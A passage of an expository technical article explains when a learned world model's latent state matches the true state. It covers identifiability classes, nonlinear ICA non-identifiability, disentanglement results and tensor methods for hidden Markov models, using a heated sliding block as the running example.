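# When learned latent states match the true ones: identifiability, causal representation learning and safety verification

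## Hidden states, observations and what counts as recovering the state

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model of how an environment changes over time. It turns observations, such as camera images or sensor readings, into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change, usually given an action. The environment has its own state, the variables that determine how it evolves and what the sensors register. The literature calls these variables latent because nobody observes them directly. A world model is trained to predict well, which does not by itself ensure that its internal state matches the true one. Identifiability theory studies when good prediction does ensure this, and how much the two states can still differ even then.

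The idea of identifiability comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. For world models, it matters in practice when someone wants to use the internal state for more than prediction. For example, to prove that a machine never overheats, an engineer has to express "overheats" in the learned model's variables, which requires knowing how those variables relate to temperature.

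### A block, a heater and a camera

The running example is a block that slides along a rail while a heater warms it. Its true latent state is the pair s = (p, T), where p is its position in centimetres from the middle of the rail and T is its temperature in degrees Celsius. A thermal camera films the scene. Each image x = g(s) consists of thousands of pixel values, where g is an unknown observation map. The position determines where the bright patch lies and the temperature determines how bright it is, but no single pixel value is the position or the temperature. At each step, a controller chooses an action a (a push and a heater setting) using a rule called the behavior policy. The state then changes in response, with some randomness.

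The learner receives only the images and the actions. It fits an encoder h, which computes a learned latent state u = h(x), and a dynamics model, which predicts the next u from the current u and the action. Since x = g(s), the learned state is u = h(g(s)), so the composition τ = h ∘ g maps true states to learned states. Nearly every theorem in this field is about what form τ can take. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2024) uses a similar scene, in which a camera films a tree, a ball and a remote-controlled robot, and calls the corresponding map between learned and true states the "entanglement map".

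Many of these theorems assume that g is invertible, so that one image determines the state. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* that this assumption separates the problem of undoing an unknown change of coordinates from the problem of lost information. The assumption fails for still images of a swinging pendulum, the introductory example in *Sequence Model 1* (Song, 2026), because the state consists of an angle and an angular velocity, and a single frame shows only the angle. Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) don't require invertibility. The observation in a POMDP only has to depend on the hidden state, perhaps randomly, and the learner has to combine several observations to infer the state.

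### Predictive equivalence and identifiability

Let M stand for a complete model: an observation map, dynamics and a distribution over starting states. Together with the behavior policy, M assigns a probability P(x₁, …, xₙ; M) to every sequence of images. Two models M and M′ are predictively equivalent if

P(x₁, …, xₙ; M) = P(x₁, …, xₙ; M′) for every length n and every sequence.

More data from the same policy cannot separate two predictively equivalent models, though data from a different policy might. Suppose a thermostat ran the heater during data collection, so that the heater setting was always a fixed function of the temperature. Two models may then be predictively equivalent and still disagree about what full power would do to a block that is already hot. Lachapelle and colleagues use a stricter condition, which requires the two models to agree for every possible sequence of actions.

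Now fix a class C of transformations, for instance all rotations, and write M ~ M′ if some transformation in C turns the latent states of one model into those of the other. A family of models is identifiable up to C if, for any two members,

P(·; M) = P(·; M′) implies M ~ M′.

Kori and Russo (2026) state the definition in this form in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*. They use "strong identifiability" only for the case where equal distributions force M = M′, and they think it is rarely the right target for a world model. For example, two models of a tabletop may store a red and a blue block in opposite slots and still make identical predictions and decisions.

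The definition compares two models with each other. It applies to the world only if we also assume that the true system belongs to the family, so that it can take the place of M′. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish statistical identifiability, where repeated training yields the same representation up to a simple transformation, from structural identifiability, where the representation matches an unobserved component of the data-generating process. Ten training runs on the block videos could therefore end with the same two internal variables, neither of which is position or temperature. Ruling this out requires assumptions about the data-generating process, which can be hard to check. Nelson and colleagues point out that one well-known condition of this kind, from contrastive learning theory, cannot be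 validated without access to the true latent variables.

Two fields supply most of the theorems for continuous states. Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) tries to recover independent hidden sources from a nonlinear mixture of them. Causal representation learning allows the hidden variables to influence one another and tries to recover both the variables and the cause-effect relations among them. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) stresses that recovering the variables and recovering their causal relations are separate achievements, because the distribution of the hidden variables does not in general determine which of them causes which.

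### Classes of transformations

The table lists the classes that recur in the literature, roughly from strictest to loosest, and how each affects the statement "T is below 80".

| Class | Learned state u in terms of true state s | "T is below 80" in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | u = s | u₂ < 80 |
| Permutation of finite states | u = π(s), where π renames the states | u is one of certain state numbers; which ones is unknown |
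| Permutation and componentwise | uⱼ = ψⱼ(sₖ) with k = π(j), each ψⱼ invertible | One coordinate lies on one side of a threshold; coordinate, side and threshold are unknown |
| Orthogonal | u = Qs, with Q a rotation or reflection | q·u < 80 for an unknown vector q of length 1 |
| Affine | u = Hs + c, with H an invertible matrix | w·u + b < 80 for unknown w and b |
| Block | Each learned group is an invertible function of one true group | A condition on the group that contains T, possibly with a curved boundary |
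| Arbitrary invertible | u = τ(s), with τ invertible | u lies in some region, of any shape |
| *Bisimulation classes (these merge states)* | u = the class of s, many states to one value | Possibly no counterpart at all |

The order is only rough because the classes are not all nested. Every rotation is an affine map and every componentwise map is a block map, but a 45-degree rotation is not componentwise, and a componentwise map that is nonlinear along one axis is not affine. So a theorem that guarantees orthogonal recovery is neither stronger nor weaker than one that guarantees componentwise recovery.

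The first ambiguity is permutation. Dividing the rail into left and right and the temperature into "below 80" and "80 or above" gives four states. A model that recovers them up to renaming numbers them 1 to 4, and two of these numbers mean "below 80", but the data do not determine which two. With continuous variables, the analogous ambiguity is whether u is (p, T) or (T, p). The labels have to come from outside the data. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, suggest matching recovered states to their meanings through known signatures, such as a distinctive sensor pattern, and note that approximate signatures can be enough.

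Componentwise maps can also change a coordinate's scale and direction. If the learned coordinate is u₂ = −T/10, then "T is below 80" becomes u₂ > −8. There is no reason in the images to prefer this scale to degrees, or one direction to the other. Nelson and colleagues similarly ask whether a horizontal coordinate should run from left to right or from right to left. This ambiguity does little harm, because a continuous invertible function on an interval either always rises or always falls. A single threshold therefore still exists, and a few thermometer readings near 80 degrees will locate it approximately.

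Rotating the axes by 45 degrees instead gives u₁ = (p + T)/√2 and u₂ = (T − p)/√2. Then T = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, so "T is below 80" becomes u₁ + u₂ < 80√2, or about 113.1, which involves both coordinates. The states (10, 70) and (−10, 90) both have u₁ ≈ 56.6, but only the first is safe, so no threshold on u₁ can tell them apart. A threshold on u₂ alone fails in the same way for (−10, 70) and (10, 90).

A rotation that mixes centimetres with degrees makes sense only after a choice of units. The usual theorems fix the units by standardizing the true state, so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Zhang, Guan and colleagues define orthogonal recovery in this setting for a system with actions. If the true dynamics are s′ = As + Ba + noise, they require that h(g(s)) = Qs and that the learned predictor be F(u, a) = QAQᵀu + QBa. The same Q appears in both equations, so the dynamics rotate along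 with the state. Converting a standardized temperature back into degrees also requires the mean and standard deviation of T.

Under affine recovery the axes may also be stretched, skewed and shifted. Temperature is still a linear function of the learned state, T = w·u + b, with three unknowns in the two-dimensional example. Three exact thermometer readings, at states that do not lie on one line, determine them. Factor analysis, the classical linear predecessor of these models, has long handled the same ambiguity by convention. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) follows this practice by normalizing the latent variables before defining identifiability. Giving the latent variables zero mean, unit variance and no correlation reduces the affine ambiguity to a rotation, but neither axis need correspond to temperature.

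Block recovery matters when variables come in natural groups. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes each learned group as an invertible function Ψ of one true group, with the groups in unknown order. Suppose the block could also move vertically. If the two position variables form one group and T forms another, block recovery works as well as componentwise recovery for the condition "T is below 80", because mixing the positions doesn't affect T. If T shares a group with a position, the boundary between safe and unsafe states may become a curve in that group's learned coordinates.

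The loosest standard of recovery allows any invertible map between the true and learned states. Lachapelle and colleagues show that in their setting, with a smooth invertible observation map and Gaussian noise, two models produce the same distribution of observations exactly when a smooth invertible map relates their states and transforms the dynamics of one into those of the other. Perfect prediction alone therefore determines the state only up to such a map. The learned state retains all the information, and "T is below 80" still corresponds to some region of the learned state space, but no finite number of thermometer readings is enough to determine that region's boundary.

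Bisimulation has its own row because it merges states that behave alike in the ways that matter for a chosen purpose. If the difference between 79 and 81 degrees doesn't matter for that purpose, the encoder may map both to the same value of u. Then no function of u can recover whether T is below 80, no matter how many labels are available.

### The right class depends on the use

None of these classes is best for every purpose. Kori and Russo therefore divide a causal world model into components, including the latent state, the action-conditioned transitions, the causal graph and the utility function, and give each its own admissible equivalence or compatibility condition. For example, the latent state may be translated by an affine map, and the objects in a scene may swap slots. The transitions must then commute with the translation, so that translating a state and predicting its successor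 gives the same distribution as predicting first and translating afterwards. The utility function must give each translated state the same value as the original. If all of this holds under one common translation, and the encoder and decoder invert each other on the relevant states, the best policies of the two models correspond. If the components need different translations, their separate guarantees do not together guarantee anything about control. Kori and Russo recommend using, for each component, the weakest equivalence that preserves the intended use. Their proposal is conceptual, and they leave its rigorous formalization and its extension to partially observed systems to future work.

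In the block example, how much of the state must be recovered depends on its use. Suppose a planner must bring the standardized state close to a goal and does so by minimizing the squared distance between them. Rotations preserve distances, so the planner can use u directly once an image of the goal has gone through the encoder. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) makes the general point that any planning objective that rotations and reflections leave unchanged can be used on the learned state without modification. The paper's guarantee covers only the state, so the model must still learn how actions change it. An inspector who wants to use the same model to check whether T is below 80 needs Q, or at least the direction in the learned space along which temperature varies.

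### Infinite data and finite data

Every definition so far assumes exact equality of distributions at the population level, meaning for the full distribution from which the data come. This describes the case where the learner has unlimited data, the model family contains the true system, and training reaches a perfect fit. Real training falls short of this in two ways, which require different theorems.

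One is imperfect fit, which can remain even with unlimited data. Zhang, Guan and colleagues bound its effect in their linear-Gaussian setting. When the encoder's excess loss is small enough, the mean squared distance between the learned state and a rotated copy of the true state is at most a constant times the excess loss divided by a margin. The margin measures how much more predictable the true coordinates are than nonlinear functions of them. The bound becomes useless as the margin approaches zero.

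A theorem about models with identical output distributions does not by itself bound how much their representations can differ when the distributions are only close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes language models and image classifiers. Under a mild richness condition, two models in this family with identical output distributions have internal representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. But the paper proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, can be arbitrarily small while the models' representations remain far from linearly related. It also reports dissimilar representations in trained image classifiers that performed about equally well.

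The other shortfall is that data are finite, which raises the estimation question of how far the learned quantities are from the true ones after n observations. For POMDPs with finitely many states, Zhang, Amin and colleagues prove, under several conditions on the system and the behavior policy, that the error in the transition and observation probabilities is at most a constant times √(H/n), after a suitable renaming of the states. H grows with the number of parameters, the required confidence and the amount by which the learned model's log-likelihood falls short of the true model's. If H stayed fixed, four times as much data would halve the bound. They also construct systems that meet all but one of these conditions and require a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of hidden states.

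Few results of this kind exist for causal representation learning. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) give finite-sample guarantees for linear models and say they know of only one other work with error bounds for that problem. They also consider consistency, the minimal requirement that an estimate approach the truth as data accumulate, to be poorly understood in this field, even for simple linear families.

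## Why models that predict equally well can have different hidden states

Lachapelle and colleagues show that perfect prediction determines the state only up to a smooth invertible map. The easy half of this result is that every such map gives another model that predicts perfectly, because a model can recode its internal variables as long as its other parts change to compensate.

### Changing coordinates without changing predictions

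Let the true system evolve by s′ = f(s, a, ε), where a is the action and ε is random noise, and let x = g(s) be the image. Take any invertible map φ on the state space and build a second model with the state u = φ(s):

- start in u₀ = φ(s₀);
- move by u′ = φ(f(φ⁻¹(u), a, ε));
- show the image x = g(φ⁻¹(u)).

Suppose both models receive the same actions and noise. If u = φ(s) at some step, then φ⁻¹(u) = s, so both models produce the image g(s). The second model then moves to φ(f(s, a, ε)) = φ(s′), so the relation still holds at the next step. By induction, the images agree at every later step whatever the actions, so even experiments with new actions cannot distinguish the two models.

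*Invariant Measures for Data-Driven Dynamical System Identification* (2025) calls two systems related in this way topologically conjugate, meaning that an invertible map, continuous in both directions, turns the dynamics of one into those of the other. Huang (2026) makes the same point in *SJEPA* about models that predict representations without reconstructing images. If the latent state is recoded invertibly and the predictor is recoded to match, the model still predicts the same future.

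In the linear case, s′ = As + Ba and x = Cs. Recoding the state as u = Hs, with H an invertible matrix, gives u′ = HAH⁻¹u + HBa and x = CH⁻¹u, so (A, B, C) becomes (HAH⁻¹, HB, CH⁻¹). Control textbooks usually write T for H, but here T is the temperature.

For a worked example, let θ be the block's temperature in degrees above room temperature, and suppose the block loses a fifth of this excess each step. A push a₁ shifts the position p, a heater setting a₂ adds to θ, and two light sensors replace the camera. Both sensor readings rise as the block heats up. When the block moves right, one reading rises and the other falls. The recoded model uses u₁ = p + θ and u₂ = θ − p. In the table, semicolons separate matrix rows.

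| Part of the model | State (p, θ) | State (p + θ, θ − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A = [1, 0; 0, 0.8] | HAH⁻¹ = [0.9, −0.1; −0.1, 0.9] |
| Effect of actions | B = [1, 0; 0, 1] | HB = [1, 1; −1, 1] |
| Sensor readings | C = [1, 2; −1, 2] | CH⁻¹ = [1.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1.5] |

If the true state starts at p = 10 and θ = 20, a push of 2 and a heat input of 5 move it to (12, 21), and the sensors read 12 + 42 = 54 and −12 + 42 = 30. The same inputs move the recoded model's state from (30, 10) to (33, 9). Its predicted readings are 1.5 × 33 + 0.5 × 9 = 54 and 0.5 × 33 + 1.5 × 9 = 30, which match the sensors.

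Position and temperature do not influence each other in the true system, but in the recoded model each coordinate affects the other at every step. An engineer who took these coordinates for physical variables would infer a coupling that does not exist. The recoding does preserve some properties, such as the eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, which set how fast disturbances fade. By a classical result of control theory, if two linear models without superfluous dimensions respond identically to all actions, exactly one matrix H relates them, and there is no other ambiguity between them.

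The ambiguity depends on the observation map being unknown. *Invariant Measures in Time-Delay Coordinates for Unique Dynamical System Identification* (2024) shows that when measurements are fixed functions of the state, the long-run statistics of one measurement and its time-delayed copies determine the system up to conjugacy. The same statistics for a finite set of different measurements determine it uniquely, under mild assumptions. A learner that has only images cannot use this result directly, because it must also learn the observation map, which can absorb φ⁻¹.

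### Independent coordinates can still be the wrong ones

A natural remedy is to require the learned coordinates to be statistically independent, on the assumption that the true ones are. This works when the observation map is linear. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) restates the classical theorem that if x = As, where the components of s are independent and at most one is Gaussian, then independence determines the components up to order and scale.

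For nonlinear observation maps it fails. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that without a limit on the observation map there are always infinitely many solutions. Their construction generalizes one that Georges Darmois published in 1952, and Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give it for two variables. It needs only the conditional distribution function

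y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ given X₁ = x₁),

which is the rank of x₂, between 0 and 1, among all the values that occur together with this x₁. Whatever x₁ is, such ranks are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The distribution of y₂ therefore doesn't depend on x₁, which means that y₂ and x₁ are independent.

Suppose the block's position and temperature, rescaled to s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1, are independent and uniformly distributed across a set of shuffled images. The learner has extracted two quantities from these images, x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂.

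1. Keep x₁, the sum, as the basis of the first component.
2. Find the distribution of x₂ for a fixed sum. If x₁ is at most 1, then x₂ is uniform between 0 and x₁, so y₂ = x₂/x₁ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂). If x₁ is larger, x₂ is uniform between x₁ − 1 and 1, and y₂ = (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/(2 − x₁).
3. Replace x₁ by its own rank among all sums, which is y₁ = x₁²/2 for sums up to 1 and y₁ = 1 − (2 − x₁)²/2 above that.

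The result (y₁, y₂) is uniform on the unit square, like the true pair (s₁, s₂). A model that takes y as its latent state and inverts these steps to recover x reproduces the data distribution perfectly. But y₁ is a function of the sum of position and temperature, and for small sums y₂ is the temperature's share of that sum. The states (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2) both have y₁ = 0.32, while (0.2, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.3) both have y₂ = 0.75. Each pair has one temperature above 0.5 and one below, so a monitor that reads only one coordinate cannot always tell whether the temperature exceeds 0.5.

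Here x is a linear mixture of s, and the uniform distribution is not Gaussian, so a learner restricted to linear maps would have found the right answer. Allowing curved maps creates the false solutions. There are infinitely many because, as Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, the procedure works equally well starting from other functions of x₁ and x₂. It could even start from the brightness of a single pixel. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, because if independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could count as an independent component.

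With more variables, the method repeats the same step, replacing each new variable with its rank given all the earlier ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, point out that the method yields independent components even if the true variables were dependent. They conclude that for independently drawn observations, no fixed assumption about the latent distribution is enough by itself to identify the true variables.

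### A rotation whose angle depends on distance

The conditional-rank construction builds a false state from the observations. Another approach is to transform the true state without changing its distribution. The simplest example is rotating a standard Gaussian state. *Sequence Model 1* uses this example to show how position and velocity can be mixed in a model that reconstructs its data perfectly. Because a plain rotation is linear, a few labelled states are enough to undo it.

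A small change makes the damage much worse. Let r be the distance of s from the origin, and rotate s by an angle α(r) that depends on r:

m(s) = R(α(r)) s, where R(α) is the rotation by the angle α.

The map doesn't change any state's distance from the origin, so the distribution of distances stays the same. At any given distance, a standard Gaussian is spread evenly around the circle, and rotating that circle by a fixed angle keeps it evenly spread. So m(s) has the same standard Gaussian distribution as s, with two independent coordinates. The map is also invertible, because rotating each circle back by α(r) recovers s.

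*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* uses the rotation angle πr², where r is the distance from the origin, which winds straight lines into spirals. Let s be a block's standardized position and temperature. Near the origin the angle is almost zero, so the second coordinate of m(s) is almost exactly the temperature. A block at average position and half a standard deviation warmer than average is at (0, 0.5), and the map rotates it by 45 degrees to about (−0.35, 0.35). A block one standard deviation warmer than average is rotated by 180 degrees, from (0, 1) to (0, −1). Its second learned coordinate then has the wrong sign, so someone who had calibrated that coordinate on states near the average would read a hot block as cold.

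Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero used this spiral as the observation map in one of their experiments, so the observations x = m(s) were already Gaussian. An encoder that copied them would have met the requirement for a Gaussian latent state without undoing the spiral. To undo it, their method needs a further training term that compares successive or related observations.

The trick also works for distributions other than Gaussians. Buchholz and colleagues describe a version, which they credit to Hyvärinen and Pajunen, for states spread uniformly over a cube. The map rotates the states within a ball inside the cube by an angle that depends on their distance from the ball's centre and falls to zero at its surface. The states outside the ball stay where they are, and the distribution remains uniform. The ball can lie anywhere in the cube, and one can apply many such maps in turn. Calibration by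 spot checks can therefore fail, because thermometer readings from outside the ball fit the true model and the scrambled model equally well, however many there are.

A full world model can also include this kind of scrambling. Suppose we apply m to the state at every step and recode the dynamics to match, as in the coordinate change above. Only the form of the dynamics changes. The new model still predicts exactly the same videos, and at each step its latent state has the same distribution as the true one.

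### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 trained models

In the late 2010s, much work on representation learning aimed to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, with each learned coordinate responding to a single factor of the scene, such as an object's position or color. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any distribution of two or more independent latent variables with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps that preserve the distribution while making every output coordinate depend on every input coordinate almost everywhere. Composing the observation map with the inverse of such a map gives a second model that produces the same distribution of images, but each of its latent variables mixes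 all the original ones. A method that uses only the images cannot determine which model produced them.

The proof goes by way of the Gaussian. Let F replace each coordinate of s by its rank between 0 and 1, let N do the same for standard normal variables, and let Q be a rotation or reflection matrix without zero entries. The map is

m(s) = F⁻¹(N(Q N⁻¹(F(s)))).

Read from the inside outwards, the formula turns the coordinates into ranks and the ranks into independent normal variables. It then mixes these variables with Q, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and undoes the first two steps. For two uniform variables, F changes nothing, and the paper's recipe allows Q = [0.8, −0.6; −0.6, −0.8]. The state (0.50, 0.84) becomes roughly (0, 1) on the normal scale, then (−0.6, −0.8) after mixing, and finally (0.27, 0.21). Raising only the first coordinate, to 0.84, moves the result to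 (0.58, 0.08), so both outputs change.

Locatello and colleagues then tested how much this matters in practice by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few random variables and learn to rebuild the image from them. They combined six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, six strengths of each method's penalty, 50 random seeds and seven image data sets with known factors. All the models used the same architecture. The researchers used six scores to measure how well each model separated the factors.

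On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. Imperfect training can also cause differences between seeds, so the theorem does not account for all of this variation.

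A more serious problem for users was that they could not identify the good runs without labels, because reconstruction error and the other training quantities had no consistent relation to the scores. Settings chosen on one labelled data set helped only a little on another. They did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 59.3% of trials when the score stayed the same and in 54.9% when it changed too, compared with 80.7% for the same data set and score with a new seed.

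Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that these methods could reliably learn disentangled representations without supervision. Nor did they find that better-disentangled models needed fewer labelled examples for later tasks, though they cautioned that few of their models were well disentangled. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion about seeds with more than 14,000 models on eight data sets. Both studies tested an earlier generation of methods, which learned from single images. Locatello and colleagues recommended moving to data with temporal structure, interaction or partial grouping information, and many of the positive theorems since then use such data.

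### What kind of help restores identifiability

The impossibility theorem covers arbitrary observation maps, but real scenes are not arbitrary. Locatello and colleagues say that useful learning may still be possible if the data have exploitable structure and the model has matching inductive biases (built-in preferences among solutions). They say both are needed. A bias leads the model to a particular solution, but whether that solution is the true one depends on the data.

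In *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022) consider a learner that allows a set of invertible observation maps, all with the same range, and a set of latent distributions. They prove that a transformation of the latent state remains possible if and only if it results from applying one allowed observation map and undoing another, and also carries one allowed latent distribution into another. Reducing the ambiguity therefore requires ruling out some of the transformations that meet the first condition or some that meet the second. Collecting more images of the same kind, using a larger network or lowering the prediction error does not rule out any of them.

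Restricting the observation map works only if the restriction is rigid enough. Buchholz and colleagues compare several:

- Conformal maps preserve angles, so each small patch of the state space undergoes only a rotation or reflection and a uniform rescaling. In three or more dimensions, with at most one Gaussian variable, independence then determines the state up to shifts, sign changes, a common scale and the order of the coordinates.
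- Volume-preserving maps leave the ambiguity in place, even when the learner knows the distribution of the latent variables.

An analogy from mechanics illustrates the difference between maps that preserve angles and maps that preserve volume. A rigid solid can only shift and turn, whereas an incompressible fluid can be stirred freely as long as its volume stays the same. In three dimensions, preserving angles imposes five conditions on the derivatives of the map at every point, and preserving volume imposes one. But a restriction can also be too strong to be useful. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that an observation map whose derivative matrix is orthogonal everywhere must be affine, which excludes nonlinear observations.

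The alternative is to restrict the latent distribution, often using richer data. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) mentions data from several environments as a source of identifiability for general nonlinear maps. In a world model, the latent distribution covers whole trajectories, so assumptions about the dynamics also restrict it. The distance-dependent rotation preserves the distribution of each single state, but it rotates two successive states by different angles whenever their distances from the origin differ, which generally changes their joint distribution.

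In the linear block, whether such an assumption helps depends on the two rates. Suppose the learner knows that position and temperature don't influence each other, so HAH⁻¹ must be diagonal. Because the rates 1 and 0.8 are different, H can only rescale or swap the coordinates, which rules out the sum and difference. If both rates were 0.8, HAH⁻¹ would equal A for every H, and the assumption wouldn't rule out any H.

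Training a model to favor a plausible property, such as simple dynamics, doesn't guarantee that it recovers the true states if the property isn't known to hold in the world. Huang trains models to find latent coordinates in which a short symbolic formula describes the dynamics. In experiments with a simulated pendulum, learning the coordinates and the formula together gave simpler dynamics and smaller long-range errors than fitting a formula afterwards. But the learned coordinates were not always an affine function of the original state. Without a safeguard, the preference for simplicity also has a degenerate optimum, in which the encoder maps all inputs to nearly the same point and the dynamics become trivial.

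### Three gaps between prediction and the true state

In all these constructions the learned state keeps the information in the true state and expresses it in other coordinates.

Two other problems need different remedies. An encoder may drop information that its training objective did not reward it for keeping, even if a safety proof needs it, and changing coordinates cannot recover it. Two models, like the pair fitted to the thermostat's records, may also agree only on the distribution of data that the behavior policy produced and make different predictions for actions that nobody tried.

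## Finitely many hidden states: recovery up to renaming

A hidden state with finitely many values can be recoded in far fewer ways than a continuous one, because every invertible map on a finite set is a permutation, which only renames the states. But when readings are noisy, two models can also differ in how they divide the randomness between the hidden state and the sensor, and then no renaming turns one into the other. Theorems about finite systems have to rule out this difference to establish recovery up to renaming.

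The simplest such system is a hidden Markov model. Its hidden state moves at random from step to step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each reading depends only on the state at that moment. A POMDP adds actions, each with its own table of transition probabilities.

### Pairs of readings and triples of readings

Suppose the block is either hot (80 degrees or above) or cool, and a cheap sensor reads bright or dark. Here are three models of this system, each in its long-run equilibrium.

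| Probability | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright reading when hot | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Bright reading when cool | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A hot block stays hot | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| A cool block stays cool | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| The block is hot (share of time) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Two bright readings in a row | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Three bright readings in a row | 0.225 | 0.2178 | 0.2434 |

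All three models give the same table of adjacent pairs: 0.33 each for bright–bright and dark–dark, and 0.17 for each mixed pair. So no amount of data on adjacent pairs can tell the models apart. But after a single bright reading, the probability that the block is hot is 0.9 in model A, 1 in model B and 2/3 in model C.

The problem arises because each model has four free probabilities, but the pair table supplies only two independent numbers, the frequency of bright readings and the frequency of bright–bright pairs. Triples supply two more independent numbers.

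To see that four are enough here, suppose model C is the true one. Arrange the triples in two tables, with the first reading in the rows and the third in the columns, bright before dark. M covers all triples, and M₁ covers only those with a bright reading in the middle:

M = [0.3012, 0.1988; 0.1988, 0.3012]

M₁ = [0.2434, 0.0866; 0.0866, 0.0834]

The product M₁M⁻¹ has trace 1.25 and determinant 0.25, so its eigenvalues are the roots of z² − 1.25z + 0.25 = 0, which are 1 and 0.25. These are the probabilities of a bright reading in the two states. The eigenvectors, scaled to sum to 1, are (0.82, 0.18) and (0.34, 0.66). Each one gives the distribution of the neighbouring reading for one middle state, and the transition probabilities follow. For example, 0.82 = 1 × q + 0.25 × (1 − q) gives q = 0.76, the probability that a hot block stays hot.

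This works because the three readings are independent once the middle state is fixed. The matrices A and B hold the distributions of the first and third readings for each middle state. The diagonal matrices D and E hold the share of time spent in each state and the probability of a bright reading in that state. Then M = ADBᵀ and M₁ = ADEBᵀ, so M₁M⁻¹ = AEA⁻¹, whose eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of E.

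Eigenvalues come in no particular order, so the triples determine the model only up to swapping the two states. The calculation fails if M has no inverse. This happens if the sensor behaves the same way in both states, if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, or if one state never occurs. The general theorems exclude such cases through rank conditions and assume the number of states is known.

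### Why three views are enough

A table of pairs is a matrix, and a matrix has many factorizations. In M = ADBᵀ, one can replace A by AR and DBᵀ by R⁻¹DBᵀ for any invertible R, as long as the results are still valid probabilities. A table of triples is a three-way array,

P(x, y, z) = Σₛ wₛ A(x|s) B(y|s) C(z|s),

where wₛ is the probability of state s. Now the same R has to work for every value of the third reading at once, which usually leaves only reorderings.

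The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. Kruskal's theorem states that if the Kruskal ranks of A, B and C add up to at least 2r + 2, where r is the number of states, then the array determines the three matrices up to a common reordering of their columns and a rescaling. The probabilities in each column sum to 1, which removes the rescaling. With two states, the ranks must add up to at least 6, so three matrices of rank 2 just meet the condition.

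*Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) gives an explicit procedure for a special case. Two of the views must have full rank, every state must have positive probability, and the third view only needs a different distribution for each state. The parameters can then be found by computing the roots of polynomials of degree r, like the quadratic above, and solving some linear equations.

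In a hidden Markov model, the three views are the past, present and future observations, which are independent given the current state. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, applied Kruskal's theorem to a range of models with this kind of conditional independence. For discrete hidden Markov models, they recovered known results and strengthened some of them. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) gives identifiability conditions of the same type for one or several observers of the same chain.

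Spectral methods turn this argument into an algorithm. They estimate tables such as M and M₁ from data and decompose them, which avoids searching a likelihood that may have many local peaks. Their weak point is that they have to invert M. In the example, M has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.1024, so M⁻¹ can magnify sampling errors almost tenfold. According to Zhang, Amin and colleagues, standard spectral methods for POMDPs also need at least as many possible observations as hidden states. They cite a 2026 extension by Shaw and colleagues to cases with fewer possible observations than hidden states, but its guarantees hold only in the limit of infinite data.

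### From a likelihood gap to a parameter error

People usually fit these models by maximizing the likelihood, and training stops short of the optimum. The √(H/n) bound of Zhang, Amin and colleagues applies to any candidate model, however it was found, as long as its log-likelihood is not too far below that of the true model. The proof has five steps.

1. The log-likelihood is a sum of log-probabilities of successive predictions. If the candidate's total falls short of the true model's by at most G, then the squared differences between the two models' predictions for pairs of successive readings, added up over the whole run, are at most a constant times H. The typical difference at one step is therefore of order √(H/n).
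2. For each action, arrange these predictions in an array indexed by time, current reading and next reading. Each entry is a sum over hidden states of three factors: the probability of the state given the past, the probability of the current reading in that state, and the probability of the next reading after that state and action. These are again a past, a present and a future view.
3. A robust version of Kruskal's theorem applies to arrays that are only nearly equal. If the true factors are far enough from losing rank, the candidate's factors match them after a renaming, with an error proportional to the difference between the arrays.
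4. So far each action might have its own renaming, so that "state 1" is hot in the table for pushing and cool in the table for heating. But the observation probabilities are the same for all actions. Two different renamings would require the true observation matrix to nearly equal a copy of itself with reordered columns. Full rank rules this out once the error is small, so one renaming serves every action.
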